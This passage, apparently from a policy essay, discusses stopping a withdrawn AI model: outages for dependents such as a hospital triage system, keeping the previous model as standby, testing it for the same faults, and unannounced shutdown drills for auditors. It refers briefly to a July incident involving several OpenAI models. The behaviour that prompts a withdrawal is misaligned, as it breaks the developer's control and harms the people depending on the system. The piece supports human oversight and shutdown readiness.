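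A public model is harder to stop, because a stop that is safe for the developer causes an outage for everyone else. If the hospital's supplier had built the triage system on a model that its developer suddenly withdrew, the emergency department would need its own standby or enough nurses with paper forms. Developers can reduce the disruption by keeping the previous model ready. This should cost much less than an ordinary hot standby, since the old model can run on the processors that the withdrawn one was using.

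The previous model has to be safe too. The same training methods may have given it the same faults, and several of OpenAI's models were involved in the July incident. Developers should test it for the behaviour that made them withdraw the newer model, and restrict what it can do until they have the results. Neither shutting a model down nor switching to an older one helps once someone has stolen the weights or the developer has published them.

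Illinois requires developers' frameworks to describe how they respond to serious incidents, but it doesn't require a working shutdown. An auditor could still test whether a developer has one by triggering an unannounced alert during a training run and timing how long the staff take to stop every copy of the model. Checking whether a model has stopped doesn't require an agreed auditing standard, so a developer could run the same drill itself this month.
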